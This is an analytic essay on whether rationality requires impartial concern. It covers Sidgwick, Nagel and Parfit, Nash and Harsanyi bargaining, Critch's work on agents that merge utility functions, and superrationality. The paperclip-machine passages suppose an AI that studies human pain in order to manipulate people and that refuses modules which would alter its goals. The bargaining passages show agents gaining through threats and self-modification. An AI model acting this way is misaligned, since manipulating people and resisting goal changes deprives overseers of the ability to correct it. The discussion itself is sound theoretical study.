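The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave Pearce's idea its best-known formulation in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick*, the book in many ways marked the culmination of classical utilitarianism, whose basic demand is the greatest happiness of the greatest number. Sidgwick thought he could support utilitarianism with principles that were self-evident on careful reflection. One was that any one person's good matters no more than any other's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". Another was that a rational being is bound to aim at good in general, not merely at some part of it.

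Sidgwick needed both principles. The one about the universe resembles Pearce's step 2 and describes only how things look from a point of view that nobody occupies. Under the one about rational beings, a particular person should act on that view. Modern science may support something like the first principle, as Pearce claims, since no law of physics refers to Jane in particular, but it is hard to see how science could support the second.

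Sidgwick also held that a principle counts as self-evident only if people who consider it generally agree, because another person's denial should make us less confident in it. By this test, the disagreement on LessWrong is some evidence against the second principle. Pearce might reply that people who eat hamburgers are not impartial judges of that principle.

More awkwardly for Pearce, Sidgwick didn't conclude that Jane was irrational, because he thought it was also reasonable for a person to put her own happiness first. He held that the difference between one person and another is real and fundamental. He couldn't prove that the two aims always require the same action without assuming that something like a just God made sure they did. So he ended his book with what he saw as a contradiction in practical reason.

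He also saw how an egoist could escape his argument. If Jane says that her happiness is *good*, and not just good for her, we can ask why anyone else's happiness is less good. If she says only that she aims at her own happiness, the argument doesn't apply to her. The commenters made the same point about a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. It makes them without believing that they are objectively special.

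In *The point of view of the universe*, Bernard Williams (2009) raises a different objection. He argues that Sidgwick's standpoint would require people to separate the theory that justifies their actions from the dispositions that make them who they are. Suppose Jill is devoted to her brother. From the universe's point of view, her devotion is useful as long as it adds to the total good, but a devoted sister doesn't think of it that way. To adopt that view, Jill would have to feel devoted while believing that her devotion was merely a useful device. Williams thinks this leads towards an esoteric morality, one whose true justification is unsuitable for the people who live by it.

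Pearce has a partial answer, because he distinguishes a theory of what is valuable from a procedure for making decisions. Jill might accept that everyone's preferences count equally and still let habit and affection guide her most of the time, if that had better results. Williams would reply that he was objecting to this very separation. His objection seems a good reason to doubt that people could live impartially, but it is weaker against Pearce's claim about an ideal agent, which might have no loyalties to set aside.

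### Nagel and the reality of other people

Thomas Nagel tried to explain how seeing that other people matter as much as oneself could give someone a reason to act on it. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he starts with prudence. Someone who will need to speak Italian on a trip in six weeks has a reason to start learning it now, even if she has no wish to study today. Nagel thinks she can recognise this reason because she sees the present as one time among others that are just as real.

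Nagel argues that she can also see herself as one person among others who are just as real. Suppose she is in pain and takes this as a reason to stop it. She could describe the same situation without saying which person she is. If the reason disappeared from that description, she could not make the same judgement about herself from the outside as from the inside. Nagel therefore concludes that the pain must give everyone a reason to stop it. Someone who denied this would be a solipsist in practice, whatever she believed in theory. Pearce also calls the standard view of rational choice "solipsistic".

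Jane has a good reply. She can describe her reason from the outside by saying that every creature has a reason to relieve its own pain. Jane then has a reason to relieve her pain, and the cow has a reason to relieve its own. Similarly, a chess player can accept that her opponent is real and has a strong reason to take her queen, without thinking that she has a reason to help him.

Nagel's best response to this concerns resentment. If a stranger is knowingly standing on your foot, you probably think that your pain gives him a reason to move and that he is ignoring it, rather than just wishing that he would move. To be consistent, you must then accept that his pain would give you a reason too. This argument works against people who feel such resentment, which is nearly everyone, but not against someone who is willing to say that the stranger had no reason to move and that she would simply have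 preferred it if he had.

Nagel later gave up the claim that all reasons must apply to everyone. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), whose title Pearce borrows for his impartial standpoint, Nagel accepts that some reasons belong only to particular people. He still thinks that pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, and the argument about Jane's cow depends on this claim. But he presents it as the most plausible account of pain and does not claim that Jane would contradict herself by denying it.

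### Pensioner Jill

When the commenter said he might be a bastard but wasn't irrational, Pearce asked whether someone who steals from their own pension fund is an even bigger bastard or is irrational. Most of us would say irrational. But Jill at thirty can't feel Pensioner Jill's wishes any more than she can feel a slave's. If she ought to respect the pensioner's stronger preference not to be destitute, Pearce sees no reason for her to ignore the slave's.

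Derek Parfit developed this comparison in *Reasons and Persons*, following a question Sidgwick had asked. He was arguing against the self-interest theory, on which a rational person does whatever will be best for her over her whole life. Under this theory, she should not care *when* something happens to her, but she may care a great deal about *whom* it happens to. Parfit argued that this combination is unstable. If she defends it by saying that the pension is hers and not somebody else's, a spendthrift can reply that he wants the money now and not later.

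Suppose Jane can take money from her own pension or from Tom's, and nobody will catch her. Either way, the money is worth 10 units to her today and would be worth 30 to its owner in old age.

| What Jane counts | Her own pension | Tom's pension |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's interests, at all times | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Her own interests, at all times | Leaves it | Takes it |
| Only her own interests today | Takes it | Takes it |

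Parfit's argument challenges the middle row, but she can respond by moving either up or down. Pearce assumes that she will move up and become impartial. She could also move down to what Parfit called the present-aim theory, on which a rational person does what best achieves the aims she has now. This theory doesn't require her to be reckless. If she now cares about her old age, she will leave her pension alone, and if she also cares about Tom, she will leave his alone too. But if she cares about neither, the simplest version of the theory doesn't count her as irrational.

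Standard decision theory is also based on an agent's present preferences, so a decision theorist can reply to Pearce that stealing from one's own pension is irrational only for people who care about being poor later. Nearly everyone does care, so it is usually irrational. Pearce's comparison is more effective against someone who thinks that reason requires prudence but only permits kindness, because that person needs to explain why the two differ.

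One commenter argued that people can make enforceable contracts and have descendants, while a person-at-this-moment can't, and neither can all sentient beings taken together. On this view, agents that look after themselves as whole persons will outcompete the alternatives. This may explain why people are prudent, but it doesn't show how an ideal agent would choose. Pearce pointed out that slaves had very little power to advance their own preferences, and that a decision theory written by slave owners could have ignored them on the same grounds.

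Sidgwick's stronger explanation is that Jane will live through her own old age but not Tom's. Parfit replied that this difference is less deep than it looks, because being the same person over time consists in connections of memory, character and intention, which weaken over the years. Jane may have little in common with the woman she will be in forty years. Even if Parfit is right, Jane could respond by caring less about her future self rather than more about Tom, so his view of identity doesn't decide between the top and bottom rows either.

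Parfit preferred a version of the present-aim theory on which some aims can be irrational, such as indifference to pain on future Tuesdays. Indifference to the cow might also be irrational on this version, but we would need an argument for that, and the comparison with pensions doesn't give us one.

### Feeling what the cow feels

Pearce also supports step 3 by arguing that anyone who fully understood the cow's terror would be moved to prevent it. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else being touched. Pearce says that such people couldn't run a slaughterhouse, and that a mind with a complete version of this ability couldn't casually hurt anyone, because hurting others would be like hurting itself. A psychopath can predict his victims well and know that they suffer, but on Pearce's account he still doesn't know what their suffering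 is like.

One commenter admitted that he enjoyed burning ants, although he thought it was wrong. He said he would refuse an offer to rewire his brain so that he could feel what the ants felt. Pearce said that the commenter was free to refuse, just as a very empathetic person is free to avoid learning probability theory, but that neither would then be aiming at ideal rationality.

Even if there is something the ant burner doesn't know, it isn't clear that learning it must change what he wants. If the rewiring makes him feel pain whenever an ant does, he will stop burning ants to spare himself, but he might do just as well by looking away while somebody else burned them. The rewiring has given him another selfish reason. If it also makes him care about the ants for their own sake, it has changed a terminal goal as well as informing him, as Gandhi's pill would have changed one in the opposite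 direction.

Pearce believes that the two can't be separated, because the badness of agony is part of what agony is, so anyone who finds it neutral has misunderstood it. This is plausible about one's own agony while one feels it. But Pearce also describes experiments on brain chemistry that seem to count against a tight link between feeling and wanting. According to him, blocking the dopamine system while stimulating certain opioid receptors can produce bliss without desire, and the reverse treatment can produce desire without pleasure. If feeling and motivation can occur separately within one brain, a mind might contain an accurate copy of the cow's terror without being motivated by it.

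### An agent with no experiences

Yudkowsky made this objection using the example of a machine that makes paperclips. Suppose the machine can predict how many paperclips would result from any action, and can search for plans that would produce a great many. If those abilities control its motors, it will make paperclips. It may need to know why people dread pain, perhaps to manipulate them, and it can work this out from how their brains function. It can do all this without feeling pain or caring about it. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who denies that such a machine is possible must say which of these predictions it could not make.

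Another commenter suggested that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might suffer, so that part of the machine would know what pain was like. But the machine would act on this knowledge only if that part influenced its choices.

Pearce largely accepted the practical point. He agreed that what he called "narrow" superintelligences might turn cows and humans into paperclips without understanding what they were doing. But he denied that they would deserve to be called superintelligent, because they would be ignorant of one of the most important facts about the world. To this extent the two sides disagreed about what to call such a machine, since they predicted the same behaviour from a machine without experiences, and its ignorance would not make it less dangerous.

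Pearce's argument fits such a machine badly in any case. He accuses Jane of favouring her own experiences over others that are just as real, but the machine has no experiences to favour. It gives no weight to anyone's pleasure or pain, so in a sense it is already perfectly impartial. Jane already cares about her own suffering, so Pearce and Nagel can ask why she doesn't care about the suffering of others. They can't argue this way with a machine that doesn't care about suffering at all.

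They could instead start from the machine's goal. If it thought paperclips were worth making because it wanted them, they could ask why it ignored what everyone else wanted. But its refusal of the thumbtack goal showed that it isn't trying to satisfy its own wants as such. Other agents' wants matter to it only when they affect the number of paperclips.

Pearce found it hard to see how the machine could discover consciousness and keep the same goals. But if he is right, the usual argument for goal preservation gives the machine a reason to refuse any module that would let it feel pain, unless the knowledge gained would produce more paperclips than the change in goals would prevent. It could instead study pain without feeling it.

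A machine that had experiences from the start would be in a position much closer to Jane's. If it already treated its own suffering as something that others had a reason to prevent, Nagel's argument would apply to it as well as to us. But if it merely disliked suffering and tried to avoid it, it could give Jane's reply.

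## Two agents who must share: bargaining and merged utility functions

A machine that gives no weight to anyone else's wishes may still have to bargain with agents that want something different. Suppose two agents can divide one unit of a resource, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. The first agent receives a share x, and its utility is x. The second receives 1 − x, and its utility is √(1 − x), so each extra piece matters less to it than the one before. The second agent values a certain quarter of the resource the same as an even chance of getting all or nothing, because √0.25 is 0.5. The first agent would need at least half for certain to give up the same gamble.

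In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash argued that rational bargainers would choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without one. Here the product is x√(1 − x), which peaks at the same place as its square, x²(1 − x). The slope of the square, 2x − 3x², is zero at x = 2/3, so the first agent gets 2/3. A utilitarian might instead maximise the sum, x + √(1 − x). Its slope, 1 − 1/(2√(1 − x)), is zero when √(1 − x) = 1/2, so the first agent gets 3/4.

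Doubling the second agent's utility to 2√(1 − x) doesn't change any of its choices. The product doubles everywhere, so it still peaks at x = 2/3. But the slope of the sum becomes 1 − 1/√(1 − x), which is zero at x = 0 and negative after that, so maximising the sum now gives the first agent nothing.

### Why the product ignores the scale

Nash sets each agent's utility at zero for the case where they don't cooperate, and then imposes four conditions on the solution:

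- It doesn't depend on the units in which we measure either agent's utility.
- No other available agreement is better for both.
- If the agents would settle on some agreement, they still do so after losing options they wouldn't have chosen.
- If the two agents are in symmetrical positions, they gain equally.

We can see why only the product meets all four conditions by multiplying the first agent's utility by 3/2 and the second's by √3. The agreement at x = 2/3 is now worth 1 to each agent, and no agreement gives them more than 2 in total. Now suppose there were a larger, symmetrical set of agreements that included all the real ones and also never gave a total above 2. By the second and fourth conditions, the agents would choose the point where each gets 1. The real situation only removes options they wouldn't have chosen, so they choose the same point there.

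The third condition is the most disputed. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) shows that a different set of four conditions leads to a different unique solution, in which each agent gets the same fraction of the most it could have received. In the example, this means x = √(1 − x), which gives the first agent about 0.618.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, which he values at 2 and Jack values at 1, they would gain 14 and 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. Nash describes the two scales as arbitrary, so we can't conclude from these values that Bill wants the ball more than Jack does.

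### Putting two agents on one scale

An interpersonal comparison is a claim that one agent's gain in utility is larger or smaller than another's. The two agents' utilities share no common scale, so doubling one agent's utilities could change which option has the highest sum. Adding them therefore requires a further assumption about how their gains compare.

One method rescales each agent's utility so that its worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1. Karni and Weymark (2024) call the resulting theory relative utilitarianism and derive it by adding a condition that requires impartiality between two people whose opposed preferences are equally strong. Another method rescales the utilities so that each varies equally widely around its average. Demski discusses both methods in *Comparing Utilities*. The second requires an assumption about how likely each outcome is, so we assume that every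 division is equally likely.

| Method | First agent's share | Share if the second agent's numbers double |
|---|---|---|
| Product of gains (Nash) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Equal fractions of the best gain (Kalai and Smorodinsky) | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Plain sum | 0.75 | 0 |
| Sum, with each utility running from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sum, with each utility varying equally widely | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Changing the units of utility doesn't affect the results of four of the five methods, but those four still give different results from one another. Each is in effect a view of what is fair between the agents, and we can't tell from the agents' preferences which view to take.

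The difficulty is smaller if "utility" means happiness. As one commenter on Demski's post pointed out, it would be odd to say we can't compare the happiness of a man being tortured with that of a man enjoying *The Sopranos*. But this definition helps only with agents that have feelings, and the paperclip maker may not have any.

Rescaling also gives agents a reason to change what they want. Suppose Ann and Ben will spend an evening together. Ann values the opera at 1, a film at 0.6 and bowling at 0, and Ben values them at 0.2, 1 and 0. The film has the highest total, at 1.6 to the opera's 1.2. If Ann says that she values the film at 0, its total falls to 1 and they go to the opera. Demski notes that agents who can't lie about their preferences have an incentive to modify themselves so that they really have such extreme ones. If Ann changed herself to value the film at 0, she would gain 0.4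 by her original preferences.

Demski reports that equalising the spread of utilities removes this incentive if everyone agrees how likely each outcome is, but that in practice people are far from agreeing. Even with such agreement, equalising wouldn't stop Ann, because she knows Ben's numbers. If the three outings are equally likely, her trick still gets her to the opera.

Nash's solution rewards self-modification too. If the second agent visibly came to value its share in proportion to the share's size, the product would become x(1 − x) and its share would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. Its utility, by its old function, would rise from 0.58 to 0.71. The agent got less before because it disliked risk and would therefore give up a lot to avoid a breakdown in the talks. Dislike of risk seems a bad reason to give an agent less, especially if the agent dislikes risk because it is poor.

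### Harsanyi's theorem

Two agents that have settled on a division may still want a single machine to act for both of them in future, and that machine needs a utility function. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, proved what form it must take. His aggregation theorem concerns a fixed group of people and someone who chooses on their behalf, and it has three assumptions:

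1. Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory.
2. The preferences of whoever chooses for the group satisfy them too.
3. If everyone in the group is indifferent between two gambles, so is the chooser.

It follows, in the form that Mongin (1994) gives, that the chooser's utility function is

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

Each uᵢ is one person's utility function, each aᵢ is a fixed weight, and b is a constant. If the chooser must also prefer any gamble that is better for someone and worse for nobody, we can choose weights that are all positive.

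By the third assumption, U can depend only on each person's expected utility. An even gamble between two options gives each person the average of their utilities from those options, and by the second assumption it must also give the chooser the average of the two values of U. A function that always preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant.

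Nash's product doesn't have this form. If either agent gets everything, the product is 0. But a coin toss between these two outcomes gives each agent an expected utility of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. A machine with the product as its utility function couldn't value the toss above both of its possible results. So the agents can use the product to reach an agreement, but the machine that carries out the agreement needs weights.

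Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* explains how to find the weights by working backwards from an efficient outcome. In the example, maximising x + w√(1 − x) gives the second agent a share of w²/4. Nash's division gives that agent 1/3, so w must be about 1.155 to reproduce it.

Doubling the second agent's utility function and halving its weight to 0.577 would produce the same division, so the weight doesn't show that the second agent counts for 15% more than the first. In *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Mononen makes the general point that under expected utility theory nobody can separate Harsanyi's weights from the utilities they multiply. Harsanyi thought that how much factual information we have about people determines whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgements.

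Harsanyi also regarded his theorem as a defence of utilitarianism. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that it supports at most a weighted version, since it permits giving one person's well-being a hundred times as much weight as another's. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark also object that a utility function derived from gambles may not measure well-being at all. The second agent's square root might show that each extra unit of resources benefits it less, or only that it dislikes gambling. Greaves replies that "amounts" of well-being had no precise meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi could not have got that meaning wrong. If she is right, this objection is mostly a dispute about words, unlike the dispute over weights.

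Some philosophers and economists reject the second assumption. If Ann and Ben have equal weights and equally want a ticket that only one of them can use, the sum is the same whether we give the ticket to Ann or toss a coin. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, and they would have to give up either this judgement or the theorem.

### What happens if they don't agree

So far, neither agent could get anything without an agreement. Suppose instead that the first agent could secure a utility of d by itself. Nash's solution then maximises (x − d)√(1 − x), which gives the first agent a share of (2 + d)/3. If d is 0.5, its share rises from 2/3 to 5/6. The first agent doesn't have to use its alternative to get the larger share, because the other agent knows that it could.

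An agent can also get a larger share by making disagreement worse for the other side. Suppose the first agent will reduce the second's utility to −1 if talks fail, which is as far below getting nothing as getting everything is above it. The product is now x(√(1 − x) + 1), and the first agent gets 8/9 of the resource, 2/9 more than it would get if it couldn't harm the second.

Nash excluded such cases in 1950 by assuming that neither party could affect the other's well-being without consent. He dropped this assumption in a second paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), in which the bargainers also choose what to threaten. Their threats determine the disagreement point, the pair of utilities that the agents get if talks fail. As with the government that wanted to deter an attack, it is hard to see why an agent would carry out a failed threat if doing so would also harm itself. Abreu and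 Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015), give Nash's second theory a firmer foundation and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the same two parties deal with each other repeatedly.

Diffractor has looked for solutions that depend less on threats by starting from "kinder" fallback points, but treats the question as open. One difficulty is that an agent with a strong threat has no selfish reason to accept a solution that ignores it. Nash's solution is probably best understood as an estimate of what agents can get from each other, since an agent can gain under it by being dangerous.

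### A hundred dollars, take it or leave it

Nash assumed that the bargainers have equal skill, and only one division satisfies his conditions. It is less clear that rationality alone determines a division. The cake game with the vengeful players was a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum, say $100, and the other can refuse and leave both with nothing.

The textbook answer is that a responder who cares only about money will accept a single dollar, so the proposer should offer no more. This assumes that she decides after hearing the offer. If she had bound herself to refuse anything under $40, and he knew it, he would do best to offer $40. Likewise, for every possible split there is a pair of plans, "offer this much" and "refuse anything less", such that neither player could gain by changing plan alone. Every split is also efficient, because one player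 can get another dollar only if the other loses it.

The forum post *Conceptual problems with utility functions* argues that utility functions can leave the outcome open, so it is meaningless to ask what two perfectly rational players would do. People settle such cases by using their ideas of fairness. The post concludes that an agent's values can't all be in its utility function, since it also needs values to decide what to do in these cases.

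We could put fairness into the utility function, as one commenter suggested, and the vengeful players were an example of this. But if one player thinks an even split is fair and the other thinks whoever earned the money should keep $70 of it, they have a new game, which may also have several reasonable outcomes. The players' ability to predict each other surely matters too, as another commenter thought, but if each is waiting to see what the other will insist on, better prediction won't determine where either should stop. A custom, a reputation, or a rule about who speaks last could settle the matter, but coherent preferences don't supply any of these.

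### Alice, Bob and the colour of the cake

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers what happens when people disagree about them. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

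If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake looks red, and to Bob if it looks green. Alice and Bob then each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy when they set up the robot, although it leaves one of them with nothing.

No fixed weights would lead the robot to act this way. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it halves the cake whatever the colour. Above 2/3, it always gives her the whole cake, and below 1/3, it always gives it all to Bob. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it all to one of them, but Critch shows that even then it can't give both of them 27.

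Critch proves that an efficient policy must instead maximise, at every step,

w₁ × P₁ × E₁[u₁] + w₂ × P₂ × E₂[u₂].

The starting weights are w₁ and w₂. P₁ is the probability that Alice's original beliefs gave to the robot's observations so far, given its actions, and E₁[u₁] is her expected utility according to her own beliefs. P₂ and E₂[u₂] are the same for Bob. If the starting weights are equal and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while halving it scores (0.45 + 0.05) × 20 = 10. If each had been only 60% sure of their prediction, the robot would have halved the cake.

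Small differences between forecasts can greatly change the weights over time. Suppose that each day Alice assigns a probability of 60% to what then happens and Bob assigns 40%, and neither changes how they forecast. The ratio of their weights grows by half each day, and after ten days it is about 58 to 1. The robot's policy hasn't changed, just as the goal of the machine that switched from paperclips to staples hadn't, but someone watching might think the robot had lost interest in Bob. Critch suggests that a person who had combined several outlooks in this way might experience the shift as discovering the answer to a moral question.

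If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so the weights stay fixed. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents Harsanyi's theorem as this special case. It also notes that, in practice, the parties must be willing to uphold the contract after the bets have been settled. Once the cake looks red, for example, Bob would much rather have the 20 he turned down.

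A more basic objection, which Greaves attributes to Mongin and the economist Claude d'Aspremont, is that beliefs may not deserve the same deference as tastes. A neighbour who thinks that red and green are equally likely will expect Alice and Bob to get 15 each from their bet, when they could have had 20. The neighbour will think they are both making a mistake, and at least one of them must be badly wrong about the cake. This seems a strong reason not to treat Critch's policy as an account of what is best for people. It is a weaker objection to his actual aim, to find terms that two parties would sign. He assumes that each already knows what the other believes and hasn't been persuaded.

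Efficiency doesn't settle those terms either, since, as Critch points out, a robot that serves Alice and ignores Bob is also efficient. He expects the parties to consider their best alternatives to a deal, and says each may exaggerate how good its alternative is.

### When would two agents merge?

By the usual test, an agent should adopt a merged utility function if it expects that doing so will better satisfy its present one. Suppose a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker both want the same tonne of steel. If they fight, 40% of the steel will be lost and the winner will take the rest. The paperclip maker has a 90% chance of winning, so it expects to get 0.54 tonnes by fighting, and the thumbtack maker expects 0.06. The paperclip maker should therefore refuse an even split, which would give it only 0.5 tonnes. Nash's bargaining solution gives each agent half of the 0.4 tonnes that fighting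 would destroy, so the paperclip maker gets 0.74 tonnes and the thumbtack maker gets 0.26.

But they may disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has an 80% chance, and a war would destroy only 10% of the steel, each expects 0.72 tonnes from fighting, and no division can satisfy both. They could solve this as Alice and Bob did, by letting a simulated war decide who gets all the steel. Each would then expect 0.8 tonnes.

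A merged utility function can't just use 0.74 and 0.26 as weights, because a machine that valued a tonne's worth of paperclips more than a tonne's worth of thumbtacks would make only paperclips. The two machines could let their successor draw lots, with a 74% chance of paperclips. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions so that extra amounts matter slightly less, which would let the successor aim for a particular division. Or the machines could divide the steel and keep their own goals.

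Merging has a clearer advantage when one product can serve both goals. Suppose the machines have half a tonne each, and could make a fastener that each counts as 80% as good as its own product. If both make fasteners, each gets 0.8. But each would rather use its own steel for its own product, whatever the other does:

| | Thumbtack maker makes fasteners | Thumbtack maker makes thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
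| Paperclip maker makes fasteners | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.9 |
| Paperclip maker makes paperclips | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If both machines adopted the merged function with equal weights, they would make fasteners without anyone enforcing a contract. They would also have the usual reason to preserve their new goal.

The table also shows why each needs proof that the other has changed. If the thumbtack maker rewrites itself first, the paperclip maker can keep its old goal and get 0.9. Inspecting each other's code would help if the utility function were a separate formula, but it may be spread through a neural network that neither can interpret. A safer method might be to build a new machine together at a site that both can watch, and hand over the steel a little at a time. If they take turns transferring 1%, and each waits for the other's transfer before making its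 next, neither can lose much if the other cheats. Both old machines then shut down, which they should accept if they only wanted paperclips or thumbtacks. Agents that can't communicate can't do any of this, so they would need some other reason to compromise.

### Those who can't bargain

As the first agent's fallback utility d rises towards 1, so does its share of the resource, (2 + d)/3. At d = 0.9, the second agent gets 1/30 of the resource. At d = 1, the first agent can take the whole resource without an agreement, so it gains nothing from making one. Infants, cows and people who haven't been born yet are in an even worse position than the second agent, because they can't make an offer or a threat.

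Such beings can still benefit if one of the bargainers cares about them. Suppose we can put everyone's preferences on a common scale, and Jane and Jill merge theirs about dinner. Jane prefers a hamburger by 2 units and ignores the cow, which loses 5. Jill counts both, so she values the hamburger at 2 − 5 = −3. If Jill's weight is w and Jane's is 1 − w, the merged value of the hamburger is 2(1 − w) − 3w = 2 − 5w, and the household eats hamburgers whenever w is below 0.4. So the cow's fate depends on how well Jill bargains as well as how much she cares.

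Harsanyi's theorem doesn't prevent this. It applies to whatever group we choose, and if the group is only Jane and Jill, the cow has no weight of its own. Harsanyi had a separate argument for counting people equally, in which an observer chooses between outcomes without knowing who he will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. Such an observer has no reason to favor threats, since he might be the victim. But someone has to decide whether he might also be the cow. If he might, he has to compare a cow's death with Jane's dinner, and Nash's bargainers never had to make that kind of comparison.

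## Agents who reason alike but cannot communicate

Two agents who cannot communicate can't bargain, however capable they are. But if they reason alike, each may be able to guess what the other will do from what it is about to do itself.

Suppose Ann plays a prisoner's dilemma once, against a near-copy of herself in another room. As in her game with Ben, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Let r be the probability that the copy makes the same choice as Ann, whichever choice she makes. If she treats her choice as evidence about the copy's, the two options are worth:

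- Cooperate: 3 × r + 0 × (1 − r) = 3r
- Defect: 1 × r + 5 × (1 − r) = 5 − 4r

Cooperating is better when 3r > 5 − 4r, so r must be above 5/7, or about 71%. If r is 0.9, for example, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4.

Ann is following evidential decision theory, which ranks each action by the utility an agent should expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. Nothing Ann does can affect the copy, so a causal decision theorist gives the copy the same probability q of cooperating whichever action Ann takes. Cooperating is then worth 3q, and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, whatever q is, so under causal decision theory Ann should defect even against a perfect copy.

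Two perfect copies who follow causal decision theory both defect and get 1 each, while two who follow evidential decision theory both cooperate and get 3 each. The causal theorist replies that each cooperator would have got 5 by defecting, because the other was going to cooperate anyway. Yudkowsky points out that no experiment can settle this, since the theories differ on what would have happened if Ann had chosen differently.

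The causal theorist gives different advice if Ann hears about the game before anyone copies her, because what she does today will then affect the copy too. Oesterheld points out in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) that she should commit now to cooperating tomorrow, or replace her decision rule with one that cooperates with copies made later. Either would be a self-modification that leaves her terminal goals unchanged. The argument doesn't give her a reason to cooperate with a copy that already exists.

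### Hofstadter's letters

Douglas Hofstadter (1985) called cooperation of this kind superrationality in a column first published in 1983. In a simplified version of his game, he writes to 20 people picked for their rationality. Each can reply "C", which pays every other participant $2, or "D", which pays the sender $5. Everyone gets $38 if they all send C and $5 if they all send D, but each person is $5 better off sending D whatever the others do. Hofstadter argued that someone who works out the rational answer should expect the others to reach the same one, much as schoolchildren do when they divide 507 by 13, so she should compare $38 with $5 and send C.

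The argument holds even if the agents don't always choose alike. If sending C makes each of the 19 others more likely to send C by x, the sender gains an expected 19 × 2 × x = 38x dollars, which is more than $5 when x is above about 13%.

When Hofstadter tried a similar game on his friends, 14 defected and only six cooperated. One of the six had flipped a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector. If rational people all reach the same answer, these results don't suggest that the answer is to cooperate. Oesterheld prefers to rely on the players thinking alike, which doesn't require them to be right.

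People may still reason a little like Ann. In an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, players defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, and 84% when they knew the other had cooperated. When they didn't know, they defected only 63% of the time. An evidential reasoner could behave this way, because her own choice is evidence of the other player's choice only until she learns what the other player chose. The usual explanation is that the players were irrational.

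### Agents too far away to meet

People on Earth usually have better reasons to cooperate than superrationality, because they meet again and can reward or punish each other. Oesterheld applies superrationality to agents who are much further away. Several theories in physics imply that the universe is vast or infinite. If so, it probably contains many civilisations that can never affect one another, and some of their members may reason about these problems as we do.

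Suppose Vera cares only about reducing suffering, including suffering in places she will never see. Her world has little suffering left, so reducing it further would be worth just 1 unit to her. With the same effort, she could help build a society full of art and science, worth 100 units to distant agents who value these things. Somewhere else, an art lover faces the reverse choice in a world with plenty of art and a lot of suffering. If the two reason alike, Vera's decision to help is evidence that the art lover will help too, so she gives up 1 unit and can expect 100.

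Neither Vera nor the art lover can see what the other does. The paperclip maker had to prove to its programmers that it had changed, but Vera has nobody to convince. She also wouldn't gain by only pretending to help, because this would be evidence that the art lover was pretending too. The agents she helps don't even need to be able to help her, as long as she reasons like the agents who can.

### One set of weights

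Oesterheld recommends that Vera act on a compromise utility function, a weighted sum of the utility functions of all the agents whose decisions correlate with hers. He argues that these agents should all use the same weights. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) proves a version of this for agents whose utility is the sum of the value of what happens in each part of the universe, if they can trade one goal off smoothly against another.

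In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob, in another universe, has 5. Alice gains 1 for every unit that either of them spends on her goal. Spending s units on Bob's goal in one universe gives him √(2s). If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

Now suppose each acts on a weighted sum of their utilities, but they use different weights. Alice gives Bob's utility the same weight as her own, and Bob gives his own three times the weight of hers. Someone who gives Bob's utility w times the weight of Alice's will spend w²/2 units on his goal, so Alice spends 0.5 and Bob spends 4.5. Alice still gets 10, and Bob gets √1 + √9 = 4. If they had spent 2.5 each, Alice would still have got 10, and Bob would have got 4.47.

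This doesn't determine which weights the agents should share. To model correlated choice, Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, a pattern of linked choices in which nobody would expect to do better given that they had chosen differently. Mutual cooperation between Ann and her copy can be a dependency equilibrium, but so can any outcome that everyone likes at least as much as the one where each pursues only their own goal. The agents therefore need some other way to choose among these outcomes.

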